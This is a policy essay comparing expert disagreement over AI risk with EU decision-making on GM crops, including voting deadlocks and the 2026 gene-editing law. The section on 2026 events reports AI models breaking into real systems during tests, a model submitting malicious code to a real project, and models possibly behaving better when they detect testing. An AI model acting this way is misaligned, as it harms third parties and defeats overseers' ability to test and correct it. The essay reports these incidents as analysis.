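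Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, call their position "AI as normal technology". They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet did, but to change society over decades, because firms and institutions adopt new tools slowly. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. In 2024 they argued that estimates of existential risk from AI were too unreliable to inform policy, since there are no comparable past events from which to calculate a rate and no established theory from which to derive one. This is an equally good reason to distrust an estimate of 20% and one of 0.1%, and officials who set both aside still have to choose a policy.

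The heads of some leading companies warn about the systems they are building. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, of a 10–25% chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe. It also quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Anthropic justifies continuing on the grounds that others will build powerful AI anyway, so developers who care about safety should be among the leaders. Sceptics can object that talk of extinction advertises a product's power and may bring in rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. These possible benefits to the companies are a reason to examine the warnings closely, but they do not make the warnings false.

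### Where the positions part

Experts disagree about how fast AI will improve. AI already does some AI research, and some experts believe this will lead to an explosion of capabilities, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In 2023 the median respondent to the AI Impacts survey gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. The estimate in the same survey was only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people within two years of outperforming them at every task.

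The institute's panel expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive later than company leaders do. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. AGI here means a system that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work and costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. The median forecast for when AGI would arrive, assuming it does, was 2050.

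Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress was more dangerous because it left society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether governments would act on smaller disasters before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. Two experts who expect the same technology could give very different odds of such a catastrophe because one trusts governments more.

Experts also disagree about whether people will be able to control more capable AI systems. Engineers can check a current model's work and correct it when it goes wrong. Experts who worry about AI doubt that this will still work when a system is better at the task than its supervisors, can detect that it is being tested and has an incentive to hide its mistakes. Experts who think of AI as a tool expect ordinary safeguards, such as restricted access, monitoring and an off switch, to improve along with the technology.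 Tests of current models cannot fully settle the question, because the dispute is about whether control will carry over to systems that people may be unable to supervise.

Experts also disagree about what should count as evidence. A 2026 essay in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence compares science to a court, which excludes rumours even when they are true. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, but scientists took about 80 years to reach a consensus on global warming. The essay calls arguments about superintelligence speculative, as Arrhenius's were, and accepts that governments should distinguish speculation from established science. It warns that relaxing this rule would be more likely to lead to vaccine bans than to good AI regulation. But it also warns that AI may become dangerous before such careful methods produce an answer.

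The choice of experts matters here too. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 people who disagreed about the danger examined it together. The concerned group, all specialists in the subject, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. A government's choice between the two groups would depend on whether it placed more value on knowledge of AI or on a record of accurate forecasts.

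### What changed in 2026

Events settled some of the disagreement about how fast AI would advance. In 2025 the institute's panel estimated the chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics. One quarter of the experts gave 81% and another quarter only 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain software for checking proofs, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

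The same happened in software. The research organisation METR measures the length of tasks that an AI model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long they take humans. In the spring of 2026, the median expert on the panel predicted that the best model would reach 3.4 hours at 80% success by the end of the year. A model from Anthropic reached 3.1 hours before the survey had closed. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) gives figures of up to 27 hours for public models, though at 50% success and on a new set of tasks.

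These results favour the people who expected rapid progress. They are weaker evidence against the view of AI as a normal technology, which is mainly about how fast society adopts AI and whether people can control it. The panel's average forecast of AI's effect on society by 2040 rose only slightly between mid-2025 and spring 2026, from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale where 8 means a "technology of the century".

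Some of the evidence on control came from accidents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Its staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to conceal what they had done. *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November over 80 alleged loss-of-control incidents, including a July breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

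Both camps can find support in these cases. People who think of AI as a tool see ordinary security failures, in which somebody set up the test badly and engineers can fix the problem. People who think of it as an agent see a system pursuing its goal past a boundary that it had reason to notice.

A further test weakens the tool reading. In July a model from Anthropic submitted malicious code to a real software project during an exercise by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. For *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often. So the mistaken belief that nobody real was involved cannot explain this behaviour, though it may have contributed to the cases Anthropic described.

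Newer models attacked less in the replay but more often remarked that they were being tested. They may have become safer, or they may behave better when they think someone is watching. Bengio and colleagues had warned in February that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous abilities go undetected. Better test results may therefore not persuade the people who are most worried.

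The split also became more visible inside the companies. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Company heads had given similar warnings for years, but these signatories had less obvious reason to promote their employers' products. Like the statement against a consensus on GM food, the letter does not show what people who didn't sign it think.

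The panel gave its forecasts of catastrophe in May and June, before Anthropic disclosed the break-ins, so the forecasts cannot show whether the incidents changed expert opinion. Experts no longer need to argue whether companies will let AI agents act on the internet without a person approving each step, or whether such agents will sometimes break into other people's systems. They still disagree about whether much more capable systems would resist correction, whether anyone could detect such resistance in time, and how far society would adapt.

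### How the dispute differs from the one over GM food

Experts disagree more about AI than about GM food partly because researchers asked them different kinds of questions. Toxicologists judged whether particular foods were riskier than their conventional counterparts, while AI experts forecast what a whole technology might do over decades. AI experts would probably agree more if they considered only the models now on sale. Plant scientists might disagree more if asked whether any future GM organism could cause a catastrophe.

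GM assessment also depends on comparison with a conventional counterpart, which does not exist for an AI system more capable than any person. In addition, an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, whereas a rat in a feeding trial cannot deliberately change how the food affects its body.

Companies have also taken different positions in the two fields. Biotechnology companies defended their crops, and critics could dismiss favourable studies as self-interested. In AI, some of the gravest warnings come from people who would profit from the product, so suspicion of industry does not clearly favour either side. Working in industry does not predict a researcher's opinion well either. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that, in the UCL survey, the share most worried about existential risk was about the same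 in companies as in universities. Both fields, however, depend heavily on developers for evidence. Anthropic investigated the break-ins by its own models, much as Monsanto ran the original 90-day trial of its own maize.

Experts and the public differ less consistently over AI than over GM food, which scientists considered far safer than the public did. Of the researchers the UCL team surveyed, 87% thought that the benefits of AI at least matched the risks, compared with 57% of British adults. But experts also thought a major AI disaster by 2050 was more likely than the public did. A politician who blocked an AI system for fear of such a disaster would therefore not necessarily be siding with the public against the experts.

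Even if experts agreed on the odds of disaster, they would still disagree about AI. In the 2023 survey, 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% said faster progress would. Such preferences depend partly on how people weigh possible cures and wealth against a small chance of disaster. With about 8 billion people alive, even a 1% chance that AI kills a tenth of them means 8 million expected deaths. The dispute over AI is therefore more like the one over growing GM crops, where facts, standards of proof and values are hard to separate, than the one over eating them.

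## How did European governments keep blocking crops that their advisers had cleared?

European governments rarely managed to vote down a GM crop. Almost all their votes ended without a result, which left the decision to the European Commission. The Commission usually approved GM maize, soybeans and other crops for import as food and animal feed, but it left applications to grow GM crops in Europe undecided for years. In 2026 the EU exempted some gene-edited plants from this approval process, but its governments still could not agree on imports of GM maize.

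### From application to decision

EU licences for GM crops come up for renewal every ten years, so NK603, the maize that Séralini's team had fed to rats, went through the procedure again when its import licence was due. The European Commission's *Follow up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026) gives the dates. Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, applied in March 2024. EFSA considered comments from national authorities and in June 2025 published its opinion that NK603 was as safe as conventional maize. The Commission then drafted a decision to renew the licence and put it to a standing committee with a representative from each government. In October the committee voted, but there was no qualified majority for or against. An appeal committee of more senior government representatives had the same result in November. The Commission renewed the licence itself in February 2026.

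A new application follows much the same route, except that the company submits it to a national authority, which passes it to EFSA.

Since November 2014, a qualified majority has required at least 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. If the standing committee reaches a qualified majority in favour of the draft, the crop is authorised. If not, the Commission can amend the draft or take it to the appeal committee, which took over this role from national ministers in the Council. A qualified majority against the draft there ends the application. If there is no qualified majority either way, the formal result is "no opinion" and the Commission decides. An abstention therefore makes it harder for either side to reach a qualified majority.

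On paper, these rules favour approval. A government that wants to keep a crop out needs many allies, because otherwise the Commission can license it.

### Eleven years of votes without a result

Governments halted approvals through an unofficial moratorium from 1998 to 2004, while the EU rewrote its laws on GM crops. *EU Member States’ Voting for Authorizing Genetically Engineered Crops* (Smart, Blum and Wesseler, 2015) covers 61 ballots in the standing committee and 57 at the second stage, held between December 2003 and early 2015. EFSA had given every crop a favourable opinion, but governments reached a qualified majority only once in the standing committee and never at the second stage.

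Smart and colleagues tested whether governments were judging each crop on its merits. They used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a vote in favour. Their first model included only the country. They then added the year, the crop species, the new trait, the intended use and whether the developer was European. They measured how well each model fitted the votes with pseudo-R², which is 0 if a model explains nothing and approaches 1 as its predictions become perfect. For second-stage votes, pseudo-R² was 0.44 with country alone and 0.47 with all the factors.

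So details of the crop added little to what the voting country's identity already explained. Austria opposed every crop at both stages, while Finland supported every crop in the standing committee. But GM oilseed rape had less support than other crops, and a carnation with altered petals had more. Among the 15 countries that had belonged to the EU longest, country identity explained less (0.29) and the other factors added more (0.09).

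If governments had been responding to scientific doubts about particular crops, each government's vote would probably have varied more from crop to crop. But the data cannot show how governments would have voted if EFSA's scientists had been divided, because EFSA had cleared every crop in the sample.

In *Responsiveness to Different National Interests* (2018), the political scientists Mühlböck and Tosun tried to explain the national differences by analysing all the GM applications on which the Council voted between 2004 and 2014. Their summary of the results, *How EU member states have tried (and failed) to reach agreement* (2017), reports that ministers were less likely to support a crop if their public was more worried about GM organisms. Ministers from green parties were also more likely to vote against, while the votes of ministers from agrarian parties depended on how farming was organised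 in their country. Smart and colleagues add that an earlier version of the study also linked votes to the share of organic farming, which it used as a measure of lobbying against GM crops.

These are correlations, but they suggest that many ministers voted on grounds other than EFSA's assessment. Ministers who follow public opinion may be doing what voters expect, but their refusals are still politicised vetoes.

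Germany and other large countries often abstained, which Mühlböck and Tosun call a softer form of approval. An abstention helps to prevent a qualified majority against the crop, so the Commission can license it and the government can tell voters that it took no decision. This reasoning works for imports but less well for cultivation, where the Commission often did not use its power to approve.

### Imports went ahead and cultivation nearly stopped

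By 2015 the EU had approved 61 GM crops for import and processing but only one for cultivation, according to Smart and colleagues. The United States had approved 115 for cultivation. The European Commission's *Reviewing the decision-making process on genetically modified organisms (GMOs)* (2015) reports that the EU had licensed three GM crops for cultivation since 1990 and that only one licence was still valid. That licence covered MON810, an insect-resistant maize that farmers in five countries grew on 1.5% of the EU's maize area.

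CAP Reform's *GMO decision-making and the potential impact of Brexit* (2017) describes how an application to grow another insect-resistant maize, called 1507, stalled. In 2001, the seed company Pioneer applied for permission to grow it in the EU. EFSA concluded in 2005 that the maize would not harm health or the environment, and has repeated that conclusion several times. Pioneer twice took the Commission to court for failing to follow the approval procedure and won both times, the second time in 2013.

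The Commission then asked ministers to vote on 1507 maize in February 2014. Five governments supported it, 19 opposed it and four abstained. Each government had a fixed number of votes at the time, and the opponents held 210 of the 352, short of the 260 they needed to reject the maize. The Commission could then have approved 1507 but did not. It sent EFSA new papers on the environmental effects of this type of maize, and EFSA reported in 2016 that it saw no reason to change its advice. By January 2017 Pioneer had been waiting for about 16 years.

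Delay therefore worked as a veto. No majority of governments ever formally rejected 1507, but the Commission, which had the power to approve it, failed to decide. Governments still had a large part in this. Smart and colleagues describe the Commission as under pressure from member states to postpone final decisions. That pressure did not always work. In 2010 the Commission licensed a GM potato called Amflora for cultivation, about three years after ministers had failed to agree on it. A court annulled that licence in 2013 because of procedural errors.

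Importing 1507 maize was far less controversial than growing it. When ministers voted in 2011 on its use in food and feed, 17 governments supported it and nine opposed it. The supporters had 251 of the 255 votes needed for a qualified majority, the closest any GM crop came at the second stage. EFSA had cleared the maize for both uses, so the difference in support probably came from how the maize would be used and not from the science.

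Smart and colleagues found that a crop's intended use had no clear effect at the second stage, but only about 2% of their votes from that stage concerned cultivation. In the standing committee, where 8% of the votes concerned cultivation, applications to grow a crop received significantly less support. Amflora is an exception, since ten governments supported growing it in 2007 and only nine supported its use in food and feed a year later.

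Farm economics may explain why GM imports fared better than GM cultivation. European livestock farmers rely on imported protein, especially soybeans, much of it from countries that grow GM varieties, so banning those imports would have raised their costs almost at once. Most farmers had never grown GM crops, so a ban on cultivation didn't take away anything they were already using. That ban could also continue without a vote, because developers largely stopped applying to grow GM crops in the EU.

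According to Commission records, ministers or the appeal committee voted 49 times on GM food and feed from 2007 until the voting rules changed in November 2014. Supporters outnumbered opponents in 45 of those votes, though never by enough to win. Yet Jean-Claude Juncker, who became president of the Commission in 2014, complained that the rules forced it to authorise imports "even though a clear majority of Member States is against". His description fits the 2014 vote on growing 1507 much better. It also became more accurate for imports later, since opponents outnumbered supporters in all eight import votes under the new rules that the Commission listed up to early 2015.

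### The opt-out as a political bargain

In 2015 the EU tried to end the deadlock over cultivation with a directive that let each government ban a GM crop from its own fields even if the EU had licensed it. Governments could do this without disputing EFSA's risk assessment.

The directive let governments with hostile voters keep GM crops out at home, and in return the Commission hoped that they would stop preventing other countries from growing them. In April 2015 the Commission proposed a similar opt-out for imports. The Greens/EFA, the Green group in the European Parliament, called the choice offered to governments a "carrot" to make EU approvals easier. The proposal failed. According to Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation, members of the Parliament feared that it would endanger livestock farming, which depended on imported GM protein.

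Smart and colleagues doubted that the cultivation opt-out would produce a qualified majority either. At least two of France, Germany and Italy would have to start voting for GM crops, even for cultivation, the most sensitive use. They thought Italy was the most likely to change. But they also thought the opt-out might work without a majority, because the Commission would have less reason to delay its decision if the governments that objected to a crop had already banned it at home.

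The first real test came on 27 January 2017, when the standing committee voted on whether 1507 and Bt11, another insect-resistant maize, could be grown. By then 19 member states had opted out for all or part of their territory. GMWatch's *EU countries say NO to GM crops but not quite loudly enough* (2017) lists how each government voted, and CAP Reform confirms the date and the totals for 1507. The population shares below are sums of the weights that Smart and colleagues give for each country.

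| Position | Governments | Number | Share of EU population |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | Estonia, Finland, Italy, Lithuania, Netherlands, Romania, Spain, United Kingdom | 8 | 42.9% |
| Against | Austria, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Denmark, France, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Poland, Slovenia, Sweden | 13 | 32.9% |
| Abstaining | Belgium, Croatia, Czech Republic, Germany, Malta, Portugal, Slovakia | 7 | 24.3% |
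| Needed for a qualified majority | | 16 | 65% |

More governments voted against than in favour, although those in favour represented more people. Both sides fell far short of the number of governments and the share of the population they needed. Under the older system of fixed votes, which may still have applied in early 2017, the result would have been 130 votes for and 140 against, with 260 needed.

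This vote would have ended in deadlock however the seven abstaining governments had voted. If all seven had voted in favour, the supporters would have had 67.2% of the population but only 15 governments, one too few. If all seven had voted against, the opponents would have had 20 governments but too little of the population, at 57.1%. Adding France and Germany, the largest countries, to the eight supporters would have given them 71.8% of the population but only ten governments, six too few.

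The opt-out seems to have softened some governments' opposition since the 2014 vote. Italy, Lithuania, the Netherlands and Romania switched from voting against 1507 to voting for it, and Croatia, Malta and Slovakia moved from opposition to abstention. Only Sweden moved from support to opposition. Nineteen governments had opted out but only 13 voted against the new crops, so at least six of those that had opted out did not vote against them. The bargain worked as the Commission had hoped in the United Kingdom, which voted for both crops although Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had banned them.

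The opt-out may not be the only reason for the shift between 2014 and 2017, since other things also changed, including some of the governments. It also failed to persuade France, Poland and Austria, among others. One possible reason is that a national ban cannot fully isolate a country's fields. GM Freeze, a British campaign group, objected that maize pollen travels for kilometres and crosses borders. Ministers whose voters disliked GM crops in principle also had little to gain from helping to license them elsewhere.

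The committee could not agree on the existing crop either. Ten governments voted to renew the licence for MON810, twelve voted against and six abstained. The Czech Republic and Sweden supported the renewal but not the two new crops, so a few governments did treat a maize that farmers already grew differently from new ones.

Less than three weeks later, the Commission proposed that the appeal committee ignore abstentions when calculating a qualified majority. This would have made it harder for governments to avoid responsibility, but it would not have broken the deadlock over 1507 if they had voted as they did in January. The 13 opponents were 62% of the 21 governments that took a side, enough to meet the first condition, but they represented only 43% of those countries' population. The supporters represented the other 57%, also below the 65% needed. Neither governments nor the Parliament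 adopted the proposal, and the Commission withdrew it in July 2025.

### The gene-editing law of 2026

The EU eventually loosened its approval rules for plants made with certain newer techniques. The European Parliament and Council's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) covers targeted mutagenesis and cisgenesis. In targeted mutagenesis, scientists change a plant's DNA at a chosen location, usually by gene editing. In cisgenesis, they insert genetic material that breeders could also have introduced by crossing the plant with a related one. The old rules still apply to the many older GM crops that carry genes from unrelated species, such as the bacterial gene in Bt maize.

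The new law divides the plants it covers into two categories. Category 1 plants could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, and the law limits the number and type of genetic changes they may contain. Once an authority has verified that a plant meets these criteria, the plant no longer counts as GM for approval purposes and needs neither an EFSA risk assessment nor a vote by governments. All other plants covered by the law fall into category 2 and remain subject to the GM rules.

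Plants designed to tolerate a herbicide or to produce a known insecticide cannot enter category 1, however small the genetic change. The reasons concern farming more than genetics. According to the law, herbicide-tolerant crops can lead to resistant weeds and heavier spraying "regardless of the breeding technique", and insecticidal plants may harm pollinators. Governments had argued over these traits for years, so the EU eased the rules mainly for plants unlike those it had been blocking. About 70% of the votes Smart and colleagues studied concerned crops with herbicide tolerance, and 45% concerned crops with insect resistance.

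Governments passed the law comfortably. On 21 April, 18 supported it, Croatia, Hungary, Austria, Romania, Slovenia and Slovakia voted against it, and Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained, according to the minutes of the Council of the EU (2026). Nine of the 18 supporters had opposed 1507 and Bt11 in 2017, including France, Poland, Greece and Sweden. The Parliament approved the text on 17 June by 431 votes to 201, with 29 abstentions, as Food Ingredients First reported. The law will apply from July 2028.

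### Science, competitiveness or a new coalition?

Lawmakers had scientific reasons to treat these plants separately. A 2021 Commission study concluded that the GM rules could be disproportionate for them, given the existing evidence on their safety. Laboratories also cannot always tell a small edit from a natural mutation, which makes the old rules hard to enforce. Some governments rejected this reasoning. In statements collected in the Council of the EU's *Adoption of the Council’s position at first reading* (2026), Austria objected that the criteria for category 1 had no scientific basis. Hungary complained that they were based on the number of genetic changes and did not take a plant's new properties into account.

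Evidence of safety cannot be the whole explanation, however, because EFSA had also found 1507, NK603 and dozens of other GM crops as safe as conventional ones, and that had not produced a qualified majority. The scientific case for the new law may have been more persuasive because supporters could say that breeders or nature might have produced the same plant, which they could not say of a maize with a bacterial gene.

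Supporters also relied heavily on economic arguments. The law refers to climate-resistant crops, food security and the competitiveness of European farming. The European Parliament promised less dependence on imports in its press release *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026). Copa and Cogeca, which represent European farmers and agricultural co-operatives, called the law a "landmark decision", according to Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*. Official justifications show which arguments politicians expected to work, though they do not prove what motivated each vote.

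An opponent's comment in GMWatch's *More reactions to EU deregulation of new GMOs* asserts that the law could not have passed the Parliament without the far right. The centre-right European People's Party, which led the campaign for the law, and the liberal Renew group had 263 members between them, so at least 168 of the 431 votes in favour must have come from other groups. Many of those votes plausibly came from further right, since the Socialists had called for more time to discuss patents and the Greens and the Left had also tried to amend the text.

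But governments do not appear to have formed a new majority in favour of GM crops in general. On 27 April 2026, six days after they passed the gene-editing law, their representatives in the standing committee again failed to reach a qualified majority on whether to renew the import licence for NK603 × T25, a maize that tolerates two weedkillers. The appeal committee also failed to reach one on 2 June, and the Commission renewed the licence on 29 June.

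The Parliament objected on 8 July, three weeks after approving the gene-editing law. HowTheyVote.eu's *Objection pursuant to Rule 115(2) and (3)* (2026), a record of the vote, gives the result as 460 to 189. The Socialists, Greens and Left voted almost unanimously for the objection, and the three groups to the right of the European People's Party also backed it, with majorities of 79% to 96%. Only the European People's Party and Renew had majorities against it. Even if the right-wing groups helped to pass the gene-editing law, they did not support all forms of genetic engineering.

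A wish to protect European farmers may explain both votes. The European Parliament's *Genetically modified maize NK603 × T25* (2026), the text of the objection, says the licence would put EU farmers at a competitive disadvantage by allowing imports grown to standards that they could not use themselves. A member who wanted to help those farmers could therefore support gene-edited crops for them and oppose GM maize from their competitors. This does not fit every group, since the Greens opposed both, but it does account for a majority that changed its position in three weeks while EFSA's advice on GM maize stayed the same.

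A changed coalition is the weakest of the three explanations if it means that Europe has become generally friendlier to GM crops. Science helps to explain where lawmakers drew the line, but not why they excluded herbicide-tolerant and insecticidal plants. Economic interest helps to explain why governments that had opposed GM maize wanted a line at all. The evidence doesn't show exactly how much each of these two causes contributed, partly because the same politicians used both arguments.

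The Parliament's objection of July 2026 was not binding, like the 98 it had adopted since 2014. Governments' votes without a result have likewise expressed opposition to imports without stopping them. Governments will not vote on gene-edited plants in category 1 at all. Croatia had asked for the right to ban the cultivation of gene-edited plants on its territory, but the final law allows such bans only for category 2. Opponents of a category 1 plant can no longer block it by delaying a decision, and would need a majority to change the law.

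## Why might disagreement among experts lead to vetoes, and why might it not matter?

European governments blocked GM crops that their official advisers agreed were safe, so vetoes can occur without expert disagreement. Disagreement could still make vetoes more common. Opponents of a product might find experts to support their case, or undecided officials might abstain and leave an existing sales ban in place. A rival view is that disagreement matters little because the experts are acting as proxies for people who want different things.

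### Each side finds its own experts

Expert support is useful to anyone in a political fight. Dorothy Nelkin, who studied public disputes over technology, called scientific expertise an essential political resource in *Savoir scientifique, politiques gouvernementales et démocratie* (1986). In *The Limits of Science for Policy*, David Collingridge gives the example of an industrial chemical. Workers who want controls cite scraps of evidence that it is poisonous, and managers deny that it is. Collingridge asks how this differs from an argument over farm subsidies, a subject far removed from science.

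If politicians use experts to justify positions they hold for other reasons, expert disagreement helps those who want to block a product. A minister who opposes a pesticide for electoral reasons cannot easily call it dangerous when every toxicologist denies it, but can present the same refusal as prudence if a few credible experts dissent. Supporters can cite experts too, but they need stronger backing from them. When a product needs approval, the company has to show that it is safe, while opponents only have to show that its safety is in doubt.

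Daniel Sarewitz, a science policy scholar, argues in *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004) that research on a complex problem produces so many sound facts that people can use them to support opposite policies without lying. He calls this an "excess of objectivity". Scientists' training also affects which facts they find important.

In 2001 the ecologist Ignacio Chapela and a graduate student, David Quist, reported that genes from GM maize had spread into native Mexican varieties, although Mexico had banned the GM crop. Wayne Parrott, who genetically engineers crops, dismissed the work because of its laboratory methods. Allison Snow, who studies how genes move between plant populations, also saw flaws but thought the first half of the paper was well supported. Sarewitz recounts that environmental and industry groups each backed the scientists whose views suited them.

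*Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics* (2017) describes a similar pattern that the philosopher Daniel Hicks noticed in the debate over the benefits of GM crops. Supporters tend to cite surveys of farmers, which cover real conditions but often have weak methods. Opponents tend to cite controlled experiments, which are rigorous but may not reflect what happens on an ordinary farm, so each side can honestly criticise the other's evidence.

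Recruited experts are not always equally right. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat. Waldman (2026) recounts in *The Physicist and The Sheep Farmer* that American doctors expected the crew to recover within a month, while Japanese doctors doubted it. One of the fishermen died about six months after the test. An official would have learned more by asking which doctors had the better evidence than by treating the two opinions as cancelling out.

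### Undecided officials leave the default in place

Officials with no strong view of a product may prefer to wait. The political scientist Peter Haas observes in his *Introduction* (1992) to a collection of studies of experts in international politics that officials facing uncertainty may adopt a "wait and watch" policy and leave the responsibility to others. Collins and Evans (2002) point out in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* that political decisions come faster than scientific consensus, so officials may often face such uncertainty. The effect of waiting depends on whether the product is allowed or prohibited by default.

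Imagine a legislature of 100 members voting on a new pesticide. Forty support it and 35 oppose it, whatever the experts conclude. The other 25 follow the experts if the experts agree with each other, and abstain if they don't. Changing the default takes 51 votes.

| Expert opinion | For | Against | Abstaining | If the pesticide needs permission | If only a ban can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
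| Agreed that it is safe | 65 | 35 | 0 | Permitted | Stays on sale |
| Divided | 40 | 35 | 25 | Blocked, 11 votes short of permission | Stays on sale, 16 votes short of a ban |
| Agreed that it is dangerous | 40 | 60 | 0 | Blocked | Banned |

The default determines the result only when the experts are divided, because disagreement leaves the default in place. With the same 40 members supporting the pesticide and the same 35 opposing it, the pesticide is blocked if it needs permission and stays on sale if it does not. Disagreement therefore has the same effect as agreement that the pesticide is dangerous when there is an approval gate, and the same effect as agreement that it is safe when there is none.

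This result depends on the voting rule and on the undecided members abstaining. If a majority of the votes cast were enough, the 40 supporters would defeat the 35 opponents and the pesticide would be permitted despite the abstentions. If the undecided members instead listened to different experts and split almost evenly, at least 12 would join the supporters, who would then have 52 votes and could permit the pesticide even though the experts disagreed.

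Expert opinion also matters only if the members who follow it can change the outcome. With 20 firm supporters and 55 firm opponents, even all 25 members who follow the experts would bring the supporters to just 45 votes. Europe's votes on GM crops may have been closer to this case, since a vote was far easier to predict from the country casting it than from the details of the crop.

In the same legislature, if the opponents' experts won over 16 of the 25 undecided members, the opponents would have 51 votes and could ban a pesticide already on sale. Recruiting experts can therefore lead to vetoes whether or not a product needs permission, whereas abstention can do so only when permission is needed.

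### When the argument is really about values

Agreement among experts may make little difference if people want different things. Roger Pielke's *The Honest Broker* (2007) contrasts "tornado politics" with "abortion politics". People who hear that a tornado may be approaching all want to survive, so a reliable forecast settles what they should do. People who disagree about abortion have no such shared goal, and more medical research would not give them one. As Pannell (2007) sums up the point in *Tornado politics and abortion politics*, science can help to resolve uncertainty but not conflicting values.

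Hicks thinks the GM debate is a proxy for a dispute about how to produce food. Supporters tend to assume a global market in which farming is judged by output and cost, and GM crops fit that market well. Many critics want a system in which people value food for its place in culture and nature. Hicks saw this on the board of a food co-operative in Indiana. The biologists among its members disliked industrial farming as much as the other members did, but many of them saw GM crops as a way to use fewer chemicals. Even with proof that the crops were safe to eat, the co-operative would still have had to decide what kind of farming to support.

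Parents who hesitate over vaccines may also accept the official figures without accepting the official conclusion. Hicks imagines a compulsory vaccination programme that prevents 5,000 cases of measles and causes serious side effects in 50 people. A health official who adds up harms across the population will favour the programme. A parent wants to know whether their own child is likely to be among the 50, and cannot learn this from the totals.

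Denmark and Austria objected in the 1990s when Britain approved a GM oilseed rape that tolerated a weedkiller. They feared that farmers would spray more and that resistant weeds would appear. British regulators had accepted that both could happen, but counted the weeds as an agricultural problem rather than environmental harm. Van Zwanenberg, in *The Unravelling of Technocratic Orthodoxy?*, concludes that the governments disagreed about what counted as harm, not about how to read the evidence. Denmark had a particular reason to care about spraying because it was trying to keep farm chemicals out of the groundwater it used for drinking.

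Even disputes about scientific method can come from different aims. *Methodological tensions in risk assessment and benefit assessment* (Todt and Luján, 2025) describes an argument over which health claims the EU should allow on food labels. People who mainly want to protect shoppers from false claims demand clinical trials. Those who mainly want the public to eat healthier food accept weaker evidence, because strict rules would also keep true claims off the labels. Better data would not settle whether it is worse to allow false claims or to block true ones. Todt and Luján reach this conclusion from a small number of case studies.

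Sarewitz goes further and argues that politics can sometimes settle a factual dispute better than experts can. In the 2000 US presidential election, George W. Bush's certified lead in Florida was 537 votes, but the count left out more than 175,000 ballots that appeared to show no choice or more than one. A later unofficial recount found that either candidate could have won, depending on what counted as a valid ballot. The courts ended the dispute in 36 days, and most Americans accepted the result because they accepted the procedure. Sarewitz suggests that a panel of statisticians would have taken longer and convinced fewer people.

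On this view, officials' values and interests should predict vetoes much better than expert opinion. In the invented legislature, the 25 undecided members would vote according to their view of farming, so the result would be the same in every row of the table. If experts agreed that a product was safe, its opponents would look for another reason to refuse it.

Facts can matter even to people with firm values. Mazur (1981) argues that people can separate the factual questions in a technical dispute from the value questions well enough for practical purposes. A legislator who would accept one extra cancer a year from a nuclear power plant, but not a hundred, should change sides if experts move their estimate from one figure to the other. Values therefore best explain votes that no plausible finding would change. Sarewitz cites surveys in which majorities in many European countries said they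 would not buy GM food even if it were safe, cheaper and better for the environment.

Drug approvals are probably closer to tornado politics, since patients, doctors and officials all want treatments that work. If so, expert opinion should affect decisions about medicines more than decisions about GM crops, even when experts are equally divided about both.

### When agreed experts steer policy

Haas is more optimistic about the influence of experts. Officials who do not understand a new problem may not know what is in their own interest, and a crisis can lead them to ask experts for help. The experts then explain what causes the problem and what each policy would do. If some of them gain posts in ministries and international bodies, their view can become routine. Haas calls such a group an "epistemic community".

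Scientists helped shape the international response to ozone layer damage from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and aerosols. According to Haas, even atmospheric scientists employed by industry stood by their conclusions against their company's immediate economic interest. The result was a treaty to phase out CFCs, so expert agreement supported a restriction. Haas predicts that officials will tend to follow a consensus, whether it favors approval or restriction. When evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, he expects politics to decide.

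Members of an epistemic community share values and a policy aim as well as a factual conclusion, which is usually not true of a whole scientific discipline. Toxicologists who agree that a GM maize is safe to eat may still disagree about whether Europe should grow it. The failure of food-safety advice to end the GM vetoes therefore does not refute Haas, but it does suggest that factual agreement alone is not enough, which is close to what Pielke and Hicks argue.

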